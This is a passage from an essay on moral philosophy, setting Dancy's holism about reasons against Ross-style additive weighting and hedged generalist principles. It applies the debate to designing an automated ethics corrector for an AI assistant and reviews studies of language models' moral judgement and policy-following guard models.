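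Atomism about reasons supports the idea that ethics can be a separate correction applied to any output, because it holds that a consideration which is a reason in one case is the same reason wherever it occurs. Dancy's holism about reasons threatens this idea, because it holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count in the opposite direction.

### Ross's duties as a scoring model

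*In the balance* (Fehige, 2005) uses butter to explain additive weight. The weight of two lumps together equals the sum of their separate weights. A moral theory can treat reasons the same way. Berker describes a version of utilitarianism in which every pleasure an act causes is a reason for it and every pain a reason against it, each weighted by its size, and the right act is the one with the highest total.

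Ross's theory, as Berker reads it, has more entries in the table, one for each basic duty: to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. For an act *X* in circumstances *C*, the total is

*t*(*X*, *C*) = *r*₁(*X*, *C*) + *r*₂(*X*, *C*) + …,

where each *r* is positive for a reason in favour, negative for a reason against, and zero if the feature is absent. When the doctor calls, Maria's confidence might count −3 and the chance to save her flatmate +10, so the assistant should speak.

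Ross, however, left the weighing to judgement. His theory does not settle whether breaking a confidence counts −3 or −30 in a given case, so a builder who wants a table of fixed weights has to go beyond it.

Ross also did not think that every relevant fact always counts the same way. He distinguished basic duties from derived ones, which Dancy illustrates with a trip to London to see his son Hugh. The fact that Hugh is expecting him is a reason to go only when it connects to something basic, such as a promise. A corrector that checked for expectations would therefore make mistakes that one checking for promises would avoid.

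Ross believed that people who see that a feature counts in one case can grasp at once that it must count in every case. Dancy asks how they could know this. The usual answer is that a feature is relevant in one case if it would settle the matter were it the only relevant feature, and that this would be equally true in any other case. Dancy replies that any feature would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one, so the test establishes nothing. He compares the test to judging a footballer's part in a win by asking how the match would have gone if he had been alone on the pitch. The same doubt applies to a builder who scores acts one at a time and expects the scores to hold when the acts occur together.

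### Dancy's case for holism

Dancy begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The same appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, so it is no longer a reason to believe the thing is red, not even one outweighed by stronger evidence.

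Ordinary reasons for action can also count differently in different cases. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy adds that nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral ones. He argues that it would be odd if moral reasons always counted the same way while all the others varied.

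His moral examples target Ross's list. If I promise not to keep my next three promises and then make another, it is at least unclear that having made it gives me a reason to keep it. Berker reports two more cases from the particularist literature. The pleasure an act would bring someone usually counts in its favour, but not when the person is torturing a cat for fun. Having borrowed a book from you is a reason for me to return it to you, unless you stole it.

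The comparison with belief is the weaker part of this argument. A red appearance matters only as a sign of something else, and signs depend on background conditions in a way that basic moral considerations might not. Illegality may be the kind of derived reason that Ross already allowed to vary. Promises are harder for him to explain this way because he considered the duty to keep them basic.

Holism is also a claim about what is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that any reason could count differently in another case, even if some never do in practice. A far-fetched example about a promise is enough to support that claim, but a builder can't use it to estimate how often a consideration switches between counting for and against an action in an ordinary office.

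### Facts that affect other reasons

If valence varies, something must explain the variation. Dancy's account distinguishes several roles that facts can play, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with a funny remark. The fact that the remark is funny is a favourer, which means it counts in favour of making the remark. An audience that will appreciate it is an enabler, because without one the humour would be no reason to speak. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a disabler, which stops the humour from counting at all. A mood that is too sombre is an intensifier, because it makes the humour a stronger reason than usual. If most of the audience has heard the joke before, that is an attenuator, which makes the humour a weaker reason.

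In a scoring model, these background facts act as multipliers. If humour normally scores +2, a disabler multiplies that score by 0, an intensifier by perhaps 2 and an attenuator by perhaps one half. A fact that reverses a reason, such as the drug, multiplies the reason's score by a negative number.

Whether a fact disables a reason or merely outweighs it can change what someone should do. Suppose a joke's humour counts as +2 and its offence as −3. If the humour still counts, the total is −1. If the offence disables it, the total is −3. Either way, the speaker should keep quiet. But if the joke would also distract a frightened child, which counts as another +2, the totals become +1 and −1, so the speaker should tell it in the first case but not in the second. A corrector trained on cases without the child could not have learned whether the offence disables the humour or outweighs it.

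### Disclosure and consent in numbers

A smaller version of Maria's case has only two facts, which are whether the assistant discloses that she is in hospital and whether she has consented. Disclosure counts −3 without consent and +2 with it. Consent by itself counts 0, because agreeing to disclosure does no good or harm if nothing is disclosed.

| | No consent | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant says nothing | 0 | 0 |
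| Assistant discloses | −3 | +2 |

Let *d* be 1 if the assistant discloses and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if Maria has consented and 0 if not. An additive score has the form

*S* = *b* + *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*c*,

where *b* is a starting value and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed weights. Under any such formula, moving from silence to disclosure changes the score by *w*₁, whether or not Maria has consented. The table requires a change of −3 in the first column and +2 in the second. No number is both, so no additive scoring fits.

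Ignoring the silent cases and sending any message with a positive score does not solve this problem. With *b* = 0, *w*₁ = −3 and *w*₂ = 5, both disclosing cases get the right score, but the corrector now adds 5 whenever Maria has consented, even if the message does not mention her illness. Suppose she has consented and the assistant drafts a reply that leaves out her illness but insults the caller. The insult should count −4, so the corrector scores the reply 5 − 4 = 1 and sends it.

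One extra term solves the problem:

*S* = −3*d* + 0*c* + 5*dc*.

The product *dc* is 1 only when both facts are present. Statisticians call such a term an interaction, and here it means that consent raises the value of disclosure by 5. So the valence of disclosure varies, as holists say it can, even though a short formula describes exactly how. It is hard to know which interactions to include. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 190 pairs, and more than a million possible terms if larger combinations count as well.

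In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticized a common style of moral argument that overlooks how factors interact. A philosopher describes two cases that differ in one factor, finds no moral difference between them, and concludes that the factor never matters in itself. In the best-known example, from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels infers that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

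That inference assumes that a factor makes the same difference in every setting. Someone who compared disclosure with silence only in cases where Maria had consented would find a difference of +2 and might conclude that disclosure is always good. That conclusion could be false even if every comparison were correct. Testing a corrector with pairs of cases that differ in one detail carries the same risk, because each pair measures the detail's effect against only one background.

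### Whether the reason is the whole complex of facts

Atomists can answer that these examples describe the reasons too crudely, because a complete reason includes what holists call enablers and disablers. They can split "disclosure" into two features, "disclosure without consent" at −3 and "disclosure with consent" at +2. Scoring is then additive again, and the two weights never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz as defenders of this reply.

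In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Garrett Cullity sets out three arguments that a reason always counts the same way. The first is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough to ensure that there is a reason. Enjoyment is not enough, since sadistic enjoyment gives no reason, so the real reason must be that an act would be enjoyable in an acceptable way. The second, from Raz, is that any difference in value between two cases must have an explanation, and that a reason for an act should include everything that counts in evaluating the act. The third, from Crisp, is that virtue words easily explain the apparent changes in how a fact counts. Lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, and the ultimate reason is the dishonesty, which always counts the same way.

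Dancy responds by following the process to its end. A promise is a reason to act, except when the promised act is immoral, so "and the act is not immoral" is added to the description. Promises made under duress are another exception, so the absence of duress is added as well. The full description, if anyone completes it, is guaranteed to contain a reason somewhere. But the absence of duress only allows the promise to be a reason to act, and is not itself a reason to act.

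Cullity agrees with Dancy here and rejects all three arguments, on the ground that explanations depend on what people normally expect. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard usually flower before the harvest, but one year they do not, and birds damage the grapes. The lack of flowers helps to explain the damage. If the trees never flowered before the harvest, the lack of flowers would not explain the damage, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. Similarly, someone goes to the pub because it will be enjoyable. The enjoyment is not sadistic, and it would matter if it were, but its not being sadistic is normally no part of why they go.

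The two descriptions give a corrector identical scores, since −3*d*(1 − *c*) + 2*dc* equals −3*d* + 5*dc*. The choice between them matters more for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher A. W. Price's worry that if reasons are large complexes of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice. A disclosure that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 versions, and a builder would have few past examples of most of them.

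Schwarz goes further than most defenders of the reply. He treats additivity as a constraint on how we describe what matters, so whenever values fail to add up, we should revise the description. If happiness seems to change its value when a vicious person enjoys it, he attributes the difference to a second value, people getting what they deserve. No example could refute additivity understood this way, so it gives a builder no assurance that the features already listed will add up in the next office.

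### Considerations that might never vary

Cullity thinks holism is true of only some reasons. Others always count the same way, and his example is making other people suffer for your own enjoyment. Even if someone deserves to suffer, or must suffer to save the world, the fact that you are making them suffer for enjoyment still counts against the act. Berker notes that Dancy himself has conceded that a "privileged few" reasons may be insensitive to context, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain.

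Cullity also explains which considerations vary. We often describe a reason by naming a state, such as someone's enjoyment, need, curiosity or promise, without saying what it is directed at. Each of these can serve a good or a bad purpose, and when the purpose is bad the reason may disappear. The manager does want to know where Maria is, but in order to choose whom to lay off. A builder could mark every feature of this kind in a table of weights and expect trouble there first.

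Features that always count the same way tend to be those that specify the agent's purpose. For example, "causes suffering" has exceptions that don't apply to "causes suffering for the agent's own enjoyment". But a corrector can easily miss this difference, because motives often don't appear in the output or in the records around it.

Crisp proposed giving the fixed weights to virtues, so that an act's being just, honest or generous always counts for it. Dancy doubts that even these are reliable. He says that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but the torturer's sweat gives nobody a reason to wipe it, because he is torturing someone. Dancy also thinks a situation may sometimes call for a cruel response. Other philosophers sympathetic to particularism disagree. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling hold that an act's being just always favours it. Rebecca Stangl holds that a virtue such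 as considerateness can fail to favour an act, but that a vice such as cruelty always counts against one.

The torturer example is more convincing than the one about cruelty. Many people would call a harsh but necessary reply severe, and use "cruel" only for unnecessary harshness. Cruelty then always counts against a reply, because the word covers fewer cases. But a corrector that gives cruelty a weight of −5 would need a detector that can tell cruelty from severity, and most of the moral judgement would be in the detector rather than the weights.

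### Whether "counts in favour" still means anything

In the consent example, consent determines whether disclosure counts as −3 or +2, and a corrector can then add that number to those for the other reasons as usual. Particularists such as Dancy deny that reasons always combine by adding. Berker takes them to deny also that any finite formula describes how reasons combine. He objects that someone who accepts both this second denial and holism can no longer say what a reason is.

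He uses gravity to illustrate the problem. In Newton's theory, the pull between two objects depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on an object is the sum of the pulls on it. If each pull instead changed with every other object nearby, and there were no formula for combining the pulls, it would be unclear what "a single pull" meant. Removing the other objects might change the pull, so it would not show what the pull had contributed when they were present, and removing the pull might change all the others.

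Dancy accepts that in a fully particularist theory, too, removing a reason is a poor test of what it contributed. He might help someone partly because the person is a friend, even though helping a stranger might be better still. In that case, the friendship is a reason to help, although the case for helping would be stronger without it.

The remaining option is that a reason in favour always raises the total and a reason against always lowers it. Berker calls a formula with this property quasi-additive. The formula *r*₁³ + *r*₂ is quasi-additive because cubing a number preserves its sign. But under *r*₁² + *r*₂, a first reason worth −3 adds 9 to the total, and under *r*₁ × *r*₂, two reasons against worth −3 and −2 combine into +6. Most possible formulas are not quasi-additive, and Berker sees no way for particularists to know that morality's formula is quasi-additive while insisting that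 nobody could write it down.

In *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, Lechler (2012) replies that they do. Suppose that reasons add up in some situations, while in others the reasons against an act count double, and no finite rule determines which situations are which. A reason against an act would still count against it in both kinds of situation. A particularist could also observe that, in every case so far, reasons for an act have counted for it and reasons against it have counted against it. This second suggestion is weaker, because particularists hold that past cases guarantee nothing about new ones.

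A harder problem for Lechler is that Dancy seems to reject quasi-additivity outright. Dancy writes that "reasons are like rats", because two that are supposed to be on the same side may turn and fight each other. He illustrates this with a joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler thinks the joke fails, because small portions of terrible food are no drawback, and offers a better case, in which you are deciding whether to go to a bar with live music. The musicians are bad, which counts against going. Then you learn that they play folk music. You dislike folk, but you can put up with bad playing in it.

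Suppose the bad playing counts −6. Learning that the music is folk adds −1, but also halves the first reason to −3. The total rises from −6 to −4, although the new fact is a reason against going. Lechler solves this by separating a fact's direct contribution, here −1, from its indirect effect on other reasons, here +3. The direct contribution is negative, as a reason against going should be, and that is enough for the word "reason" to make sense.

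This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it requires direct contributions to obey a rule, and so narrows the variability that particularists can claim. It also affects how people should read a corrector's explanations. If a corrector lists "bad musicians" and "folk music" as two reasons against an evening out, a reader would naturally assume that a different style of music would make the evening better, when in this example it would make it worse.

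### What happens when experimenters add a detail

Computer scientists have collected many cases in which a detail changes a moral verdict. An early system, described in *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), extended Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, which judged short descriptions without context. Offering someone coffee is fine, and kind if the person is a colleague, but irresponsible if the person is a toddler. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a second model to ask about such details. For each question, the system generated one answer that would strengthen Delphi's verdict and one that would weaken it, and it was rewarded when Delphi's judgements of the two differed sharply.

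About 25% of the answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgement, compared with 21% for a version trained without the reward. Human judges could think of both a strengthening and a weakening answer 44% of the time. Simply asking "why" also did fairly well, at 37%, which fits Cullity's claim that purposes often determine what a consideration counts for.

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used language models to write 578,000 contexts that make 115,000 actions more or less acceptable. People rated about 86% of a sample as valid. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable for revenge. Some contexts combine several details. Setting a fire is more acceptable when camping, but not when camping in a field of dry grass.

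These collections show that a corrector needs details, as do the experiments in which a situational update changed the right answer. They are weaker evidence for holism than they look. An atomist expects a verdict to flip when a new detail brings a new reason with it. Revenge counts against a fire, but it also counts against a letter or a lawsuit, so it may simply add its own fixed weight. To find out whether a detail changes what another feature counts for, an experimenter needs all four cells of the consent table: neither fact, each fact alone, and both together. The interaction is then

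*S*(both) − *S*(first only) − *S*(second only) + *S*(neither),

which is 2 − (−3) − 0 + 0 = 5 for disclosure and consent, and would be 0 if the weights were fixed.

More recently, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured the effect of details more carefully in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took dilemmas in which an agent must decide whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the agent. The variations made nearly all of the 22 language models tested more likely to endorse breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

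Only the change from strangers to family clearly adds a new fact. The other two variations mainly draw attention to consequences already in the dilemma, so a corrector with fixed weights and all the facts should not have changed its judgment at all in response to them.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Relationships shifted people's answers most, by 12 points, and explicit benefits least, by 8, whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift its answers when they did. The small model OpenHermes-2.5 agreed with them on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts in response to emotional details followed theirs fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, but its shifts in response to relationships barely correlated with theirs, at 0.09.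 Twenty dilemmas are too few for precise comparisons, but the results suggest that testing a corrector only on plain cases reveals little about how it will respond to such details.

Some verdicts flip for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) retold 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum without changing the conflicts themselves. Small edits, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what the four models' own inconsistency would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. ClarifyDelphi's 25% came from a different model and task, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but together they show why an experiment on added details needs a control in which nothing relevant changes.

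In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of whether language models add up moral considerations. They asked ten models which of two people was morally better. In one round, each person was described by a single act, and the models' choices gave each of 229 acts an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. In the other round, each person was described by two acts. If the models simply add, the sum of the two acts' ratings should predict how a person who did both fares in these comparisons.

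The sums mostly predicted the ratings of pairs, accounting for 73% of the variation. But when the sums were nearly equal, all ten models rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong higher than people with two minor virtues. The average advantage was 35 points, which in chess would mean winning about 55% of games. Human judges were divided on five comparisons of this kind, while the models' ratings favoured the same side every time.

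The 73% gives atomists some support. But the experiment was an easy test for atomism, because the two acts were separate episodes in a person's life, each from a different area of morality. Neither was likely to disable or reverse the other's moral significance, as consent does to that of disclosure. Fixed weights still misjudged how much an act counted, though for a corrector this is a less serious error than misjudging whether the act counted as good or bad.

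### What each view predicts for a corrector

If atomism is true, a builder who finds the right features and weighs them correctly can expect those features and weights to apply elsewhere. The corrector may still fail in a new situation because it does not recognize a promise made in an unfamiliar form, or because the situation has a feature that nobody listed. Better detectors and a longer list would fix these failures without changing the existing weights.

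Holism predicts a different kind of failure, in which the corrector recognizes a familiar feature perfectly well and counts it the wrong way. Suppose a builder trains a corrector on messages from offices where 5% of the people mentioned have consented to disclosure. The corrector detects disclosures but not consent, so it learns one average weight:

0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 2 = −2.75.

It blocks every disclosure and is wrong in 5% of them. The builder then installs it in a patients' support group where 90% of members have agreed to share their news. It still blocks every disclosure, and is now wrong in 90% of them. Each disclosure scores −2.75 as before, well below zero, so a rule that sent only borderline cases to a human would send none of them. The builder could not have seen the problem in the test results from the offices, because disclosures people had agreed to were rare there.

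An atomist would say that the builder chose the wrong feature, and that "disclosure without consent" would have transferred. That is correct, and the builder could easily fix the mistake in this case. But holists expect how consent counts to depend on further conditions, such as whether Maria was sedated when she gave it.

Researchers can find moral features inside language models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models with 73 pairs of short prompts that differ in a morally relevant way. In every model, the researchers found components whose output shifted the moral answer when copied from one version of a pair into the other. They also found learned features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones. But knowing that a prompt is about a moral matter isn't enough to know which way the matter counts. In the paper's opening example,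 a model completing a sentence about stealing medicine for a dying child may prefer "justified" to "wrong". A theft detector would correctly identify the theft but might still mislead the corrector.

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) gives an older example of the repair that atomists recommend. The researchers were predicting people's choices about whom a driverless car should spare. Their simple model, which gave weights to principles such as sparing those who cross the road legally, did worse than a neural network. When they examined what the network had learned, they found that people put humans before animals regardless of who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve. They added this type of dilemma and five others to the model as features, which raised its accuracy to 77.1% and nearly closed the gap. Six features were enough because the designers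 of the original experiment had built their dilemmas from those same six types, but nobody designs the calls that come in about Maria.

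## Whether exceptions can be written into the rules

Consent changes whether disclosing Maria's illness counts for or against a message, but the change is regular enough that one extra term in the formula described it. The main generalist answer to holism builds on cases like this. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, grant that reasons depend on context but argue that this dependence can follow rules. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is malicious" is a general principle, even though it lets pleasure count in one case and not in another. If people can write such exceptions down, someone building a corrector can keep the principles and add the exceptions.

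### Context-dependence that follows rules

In his exchange with Cullity, Richard Holton illustrates the point with compost. The worms in a compost heap thrive at a certain acidity. Alkaline scraps help a heap that is too acid and harm one that is already too alkaline, so compost is holistic in Dancy's sense. But a gardener can work out what the worms need and derive rules from that, provided the rules mention the state of the heap as well as the scraps.

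According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge suggest that Kant's moral theory has the same structure. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. *Reasons and Moral Principles* (Väyrynen 2018) gives a simpler example, in which having promised to do something is necessarily a reason to do it unless the promise came from deception or duress. An atomist could cover the same cases by making the reason an "uncoerced and informed promise", but Väyrynen's version treats the absence of duress as a background condition, as holists do.

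Dancy replies that even if holism leaves room for principles, it would be "a sort of cosmic accident" if a set of them covered all our reasons. If any consideration can count for or against an act depending on the context, nothing requires all these variations to fit a set of rules.

McKeever and Ridge answer that whether a principle is an accident depends on why it is true. If being good is the same thing as being a pleasure free of malice, just as being water is the same thing as being H₂O, then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

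Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism* (2006) offers an answer that does not need an identity of this sort. His example is luck egalitarianism, the view that we have reason to favour people who are worse off than others when distributing benefits, but only if they are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Luck egalitarians think undeserved inequality is unfair and deserved inequality is not, so only reducing undeserved inequality promotes fairness. If they are right about fairness, it explains both the rule and its exception.

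Both answers show that a principle with exceptions need not be an accident, but neither shows that real morality consists of such principles, and Väyrynen says he cannot prove that his account covers every moral reason. For someone building a corrector, an accidental pattern would work as well as a necessary one as long as it held. But a builder who knows why a rule has its exceptions can predict some that nobody has met yet, and so has more reason to trust the rule in new cases than one who has only noticed a pattern.

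### What each kind of exception clause asks of a corrector

Philosophers have proposed several ways to write exceptions into a principle. The table applies them to the principle that breaking Maria's confidence counts against sending a message.

| Kind of clause | Breaking Maria's confidence counts against sending the message… | What the corrector must find out |
|---|---|---|
| List of exceptions | unless she has consented | whether she has consented |
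| Default principle | unless something about the situation prevents it from counting | whether anything prevents it |
| Hedged principle | provided that sending it would fail to respect what makes confidences matter | what makes them matter, and whether sending the message respects it |
| "That's it" clause | and rules it out, if no further relevant facts and principles change the verdict | whether any do |
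| Privileged conditions | in normal circumstances | whether the circumstances are normal in the right sense |

Exceptions are easiest to check when the rule lists them. Deciding whether Maria has consented may take some judgement, but the corrector at least knows what to look for. However, a list may become too long to use, and it gives no reason for its entries. Väyrynen makes the second complaint about Brad Hooker's principle that lying counts against an act except perhaps when people have agreed to try to deceive one another, as in games of bluff. The principle may be true, but it doesn't explain why bluffing belongs on the list and other lies do not.

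McKeever and Ridge's default principles avoid the long list by leaving the exceptions unnamed. Such a principle identifies a feature that gives a reason, other things being equal. Väyrynen objects to clauses of the form "unless some feature of the situation prevents it" because they give no account of which features would prevent it. A corrector given only such a clause would need moral judgement to apply it.

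Default principles are only the first stage of McKeever and Ridge's theory. They also argue that a wise person can judge reliably in unfamiliar circumstances only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and disablers affect them in regular ways. If so, someone could in principle replace the vague clause with a complete list. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes the objection that this argument assumes too much about practical wisdom, which may be wide-ranging and still fail in a completely new situation. A builder has the same reason to doubt that a complete list lies behind sensible people's judgements, even though they handle most calls about Maria.

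Väyrynen's hedged principles refer to the explanation of a reason instead of its exceptions. Väyrynen starts from the claim that whenever a fact is a moral reason, something explains why it is one. For promises, the explanation might be that keeping them sustains a useful practice, or that it meets expectations the promiser has created. Väyrynen calls this the "designated relation", and the general form of a hedged principle is:

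Any act that is *F* is *M* because it is *F*, provided that it stands in the designated relation for *F* and *M*.

Here *F* might be "something one has promised to do" and *M* "right, as far as that goes". Suppose Mark manipulates Hannah into promising never to speak badly of him, however he treats her. Keeping this promise would not support a useful practice, because it would let people use promises to control others. Hannah also doesn't owe it to Mark to meet expectations he created by manipulating her. The considerations that make ordinary promises binding therefore also explain why this promise gives her no reason to keep it.

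This kind of principle can cover exceptions that nobody has listed. *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (Vayrynen, 2009) argues that people can grasp one without knowing any particular list of its exceptions. Suppose keeping Maria's confidences matters because it gives her control over what others know about her. Then her ordinary consent makes disclosure acceptable, because she is using that control, but consent she gave while sedated does not. A corrector that understood the principle could work this out even if its builder had never thought of sedation.

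But the corrector would have to understand the principle, and people disagree about why moral principles hold. A harmless disclosure is an exception if confidences matter only because breaking them does harm, but not if they matter because they protect people's control over information. A principle may also seem to have more than one explanation. Väyrynen considers whether killing is wrong sometimes because it frustrates the victim's interests and sometimes because it violates their dignity, and replies that there could then be two principles about killing. Väyrynen accepts that applying hedged principles takes sensitivity and judgement, and does not require anyone to be able to state the designated relation in non-moral terms. A corrector that could check the hedging clause would therefore already have much of the moral understanding that the rules were supposed to replace.

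Holton's "that's it" clause solves a problem in logic. Adding a premise to a valid argument cannot make it invalid. But "this is a killing, and killing is wrong, so this is wrong" seems to fail once someone adds that the killing was in self-defence. Holton's solution is to include the claim that nothing relevant is missing:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
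3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

The third premise, "That's it", means that no true moral principle, together with the facts, supersedes the principles in the argument. A principle supersedes another if it applies to a more specific kind of case and leads to an incompatible verdict. When the killing is in self-defence, a principle permitting self-defence supersedes the one against killing, so the third premise is false and the argument, though still valid, proves nothing about this case.

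Holton uses this to defend an unusual kind of particularism. He allows that every true moral verdict may follow from some finite set of true principles, but thinks no single finite set yields them all, because the exceptions never run out. He compares this with Gödel's result that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, although each truth follows from some set. On this view, a corrector could never confirm "that's it" by searching its own rules, since a principle it lacks might supersede the ones it has. Holton similarly concludes that people can use principles to justify a verdict, but that principles are not much help in finding one, "since we can never be sure which set of principles to start with".

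Mark Lance and Margaret Little restrict principles to privileged conditions. Lying is wrong under those conditions, but they may not hold when a murderer comes to the door looking for information. They may also fail in a game where deception is part of the fun, because the rule against lying has lost its point there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this second kind of exception makes Lance and Little's proposal broader than Holton's, since no rival principle has to supersede the rule.

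A corrector could not identify privileged conditions by counting cases. Lance and Little compare moral principles to statements such as "tigers have stripes", and Ravi Thakral, who develops the comparison, points out that such statements differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is acceptable even though most mosquitoes don't. Similarly, if 90% of a support group's members have agreed to let others share their news, most confidences there no longer bind, but the other 10% of members are owed silence as much as anyone. Deciding which conditions are privileged requires knowing what the rule is for, and that takes the same judgement that Väyrynen's principles need.

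### The hospital message in default logic

Unlike these, John Horty's proposal comes with a procedure for reaching a verdict. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty 2007) models reasons with default logic, a branch of logic for conclusions that people may withdraw when they learn more. A default is a rule of the form "if *A*, then presume *B*". When a default applies, the fact *A* is a reason for *B*.

Suppose Maria told the assistant about her illness in confidence, and a builder gives the corrector three defaults:

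- *d*₁: if Maria spoke in confidence, do not send the message.
- *d*₂: if Maria has since consented to this caller's knowing, set *d*₁ aside.
- *d*₃: if silence would endanger a life, send the message.

The second default makes consent a disabler, and the builder ranks *d*₃ above *d*₁. A default applies if its condition is true and no other default has set it aside. If two applicable defaults conflict, the higher-ranked one wins. The corrector blocks the message if the winning defaults forbid it, and otherwise passes it.

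| Caller | Facts | Defaults that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | confidence | *d*₁ | block |
| Colleague | confidence, consent | *d*₂, which sets *d*₁ aside | pass |
| Doctor | confidence, danger to life | *d*₁ and *d*₃, and *d*₃ wins | pass |

The assistant sends the message to both the colleague and the doctor, but for different reasons. Maria's consent cancels confidentiality as a reason against telling the colleague. Confidentiality is still a reason against telling the doctor, but the danger to her flatmate outweighs it, so the assistant may owe Maria an explanation afterwards. If the builder had not ranked the defaults, the logic would have allowed two answers when the doctor called, sending the message or withholding it, with no way to choose between them.

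Exceptions can have their own exceptions. The builder can add *d*₄, which sets *d*₂ aside if Maria was sedated when she consented. Her consent then no longer cancels *d*₁, and the corrector blocks the message to the colleague. The system can describe the changes in valence that holists emphasize, and every change follows from a rule. Horty uses the system to examine Dancy's argument from holism to an extreme form of particularism, and Väyrynen lists Horty's work among attempts to explain enablers and disablers through general principles of reasoning.

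Horty's system is the best suited of these proposals to an automatic corrector, because once a builder has supplied the facts, defaults and rankings, a program can check the exceptions without any moral judgement. But someone must first decide that saving a life outranks keeping a confidence, and whether a nod from a hospital bed is consent. The system also allows defaults to determine the rankings, so a hospital and a newspaper could rank the same considerations differently, but someone has to write those defaults too. The system does not detect missing rules. Without *d*₄, it treats consent under sedation like any other consent and passes the message.

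### Whether guards can apply written exceptions

If hedged generalism is right that the principles are sound and their exceptions are regular, a rule-based corrector should make errors mostly in cases that involve an exception. These errors should become rarer as people state the exceptions.

In 2022, Jin, Levine and colleagues introduced an early test called MoralExceptQA. They compared models' verdicts with people's on 148 short cases in which someone breaks a rule, such as the one against jumping a queue. They had a language model consider what the rule was for and who would gain or lose before it judged each case, which is close to how Väyrynen's principles work. This beat the existing models they tested by about 6 points on the F1 score, though those models are now long out of date.

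Since then, developers have built guards that read a written policy, whereas earlier guards mostly sorted text into fixed categories of risk. An organisation can change the newer guards' rules by editing a document instead of retraining the guard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards follow such policies, using 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots on subjects such as privacy, fraud and discrimination. Each conversation came with three policies, and the guard had to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

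The first policy contained only separate rules, some that applied to the conversation and others that were on the same topic but irrelevant. The second added exceptions, which could waive a rule, and conditions, which could make a rule stricter. In one example, a user's deadline and pressure from an editor trigger an exception that waives one rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it breaks the exception's requirement. The third policy kept this structure but replaced the familiar concepts with invented ones, so that guards could not rely on prior knowledge of safety rules.

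The table shows how often each model's list exactly matched the correct one. The last two columns are from a second version of the test, in which the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the parts of the policy relevant to it.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
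| Separate rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| Invented framework | 33.0 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 12.1% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is a dedicated guard. GPT-5.5 had the best average on a score that allowed a few mistakes, with 70.7%, 56.8% and 32.9% on the three kinds of policy. Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches than GPT-5.5 on the first and third kinds, at 58.1% and 13.7%. The scores exclude cases in which a model refused to answer, which were 7.9% of GPT-5.5's cases.

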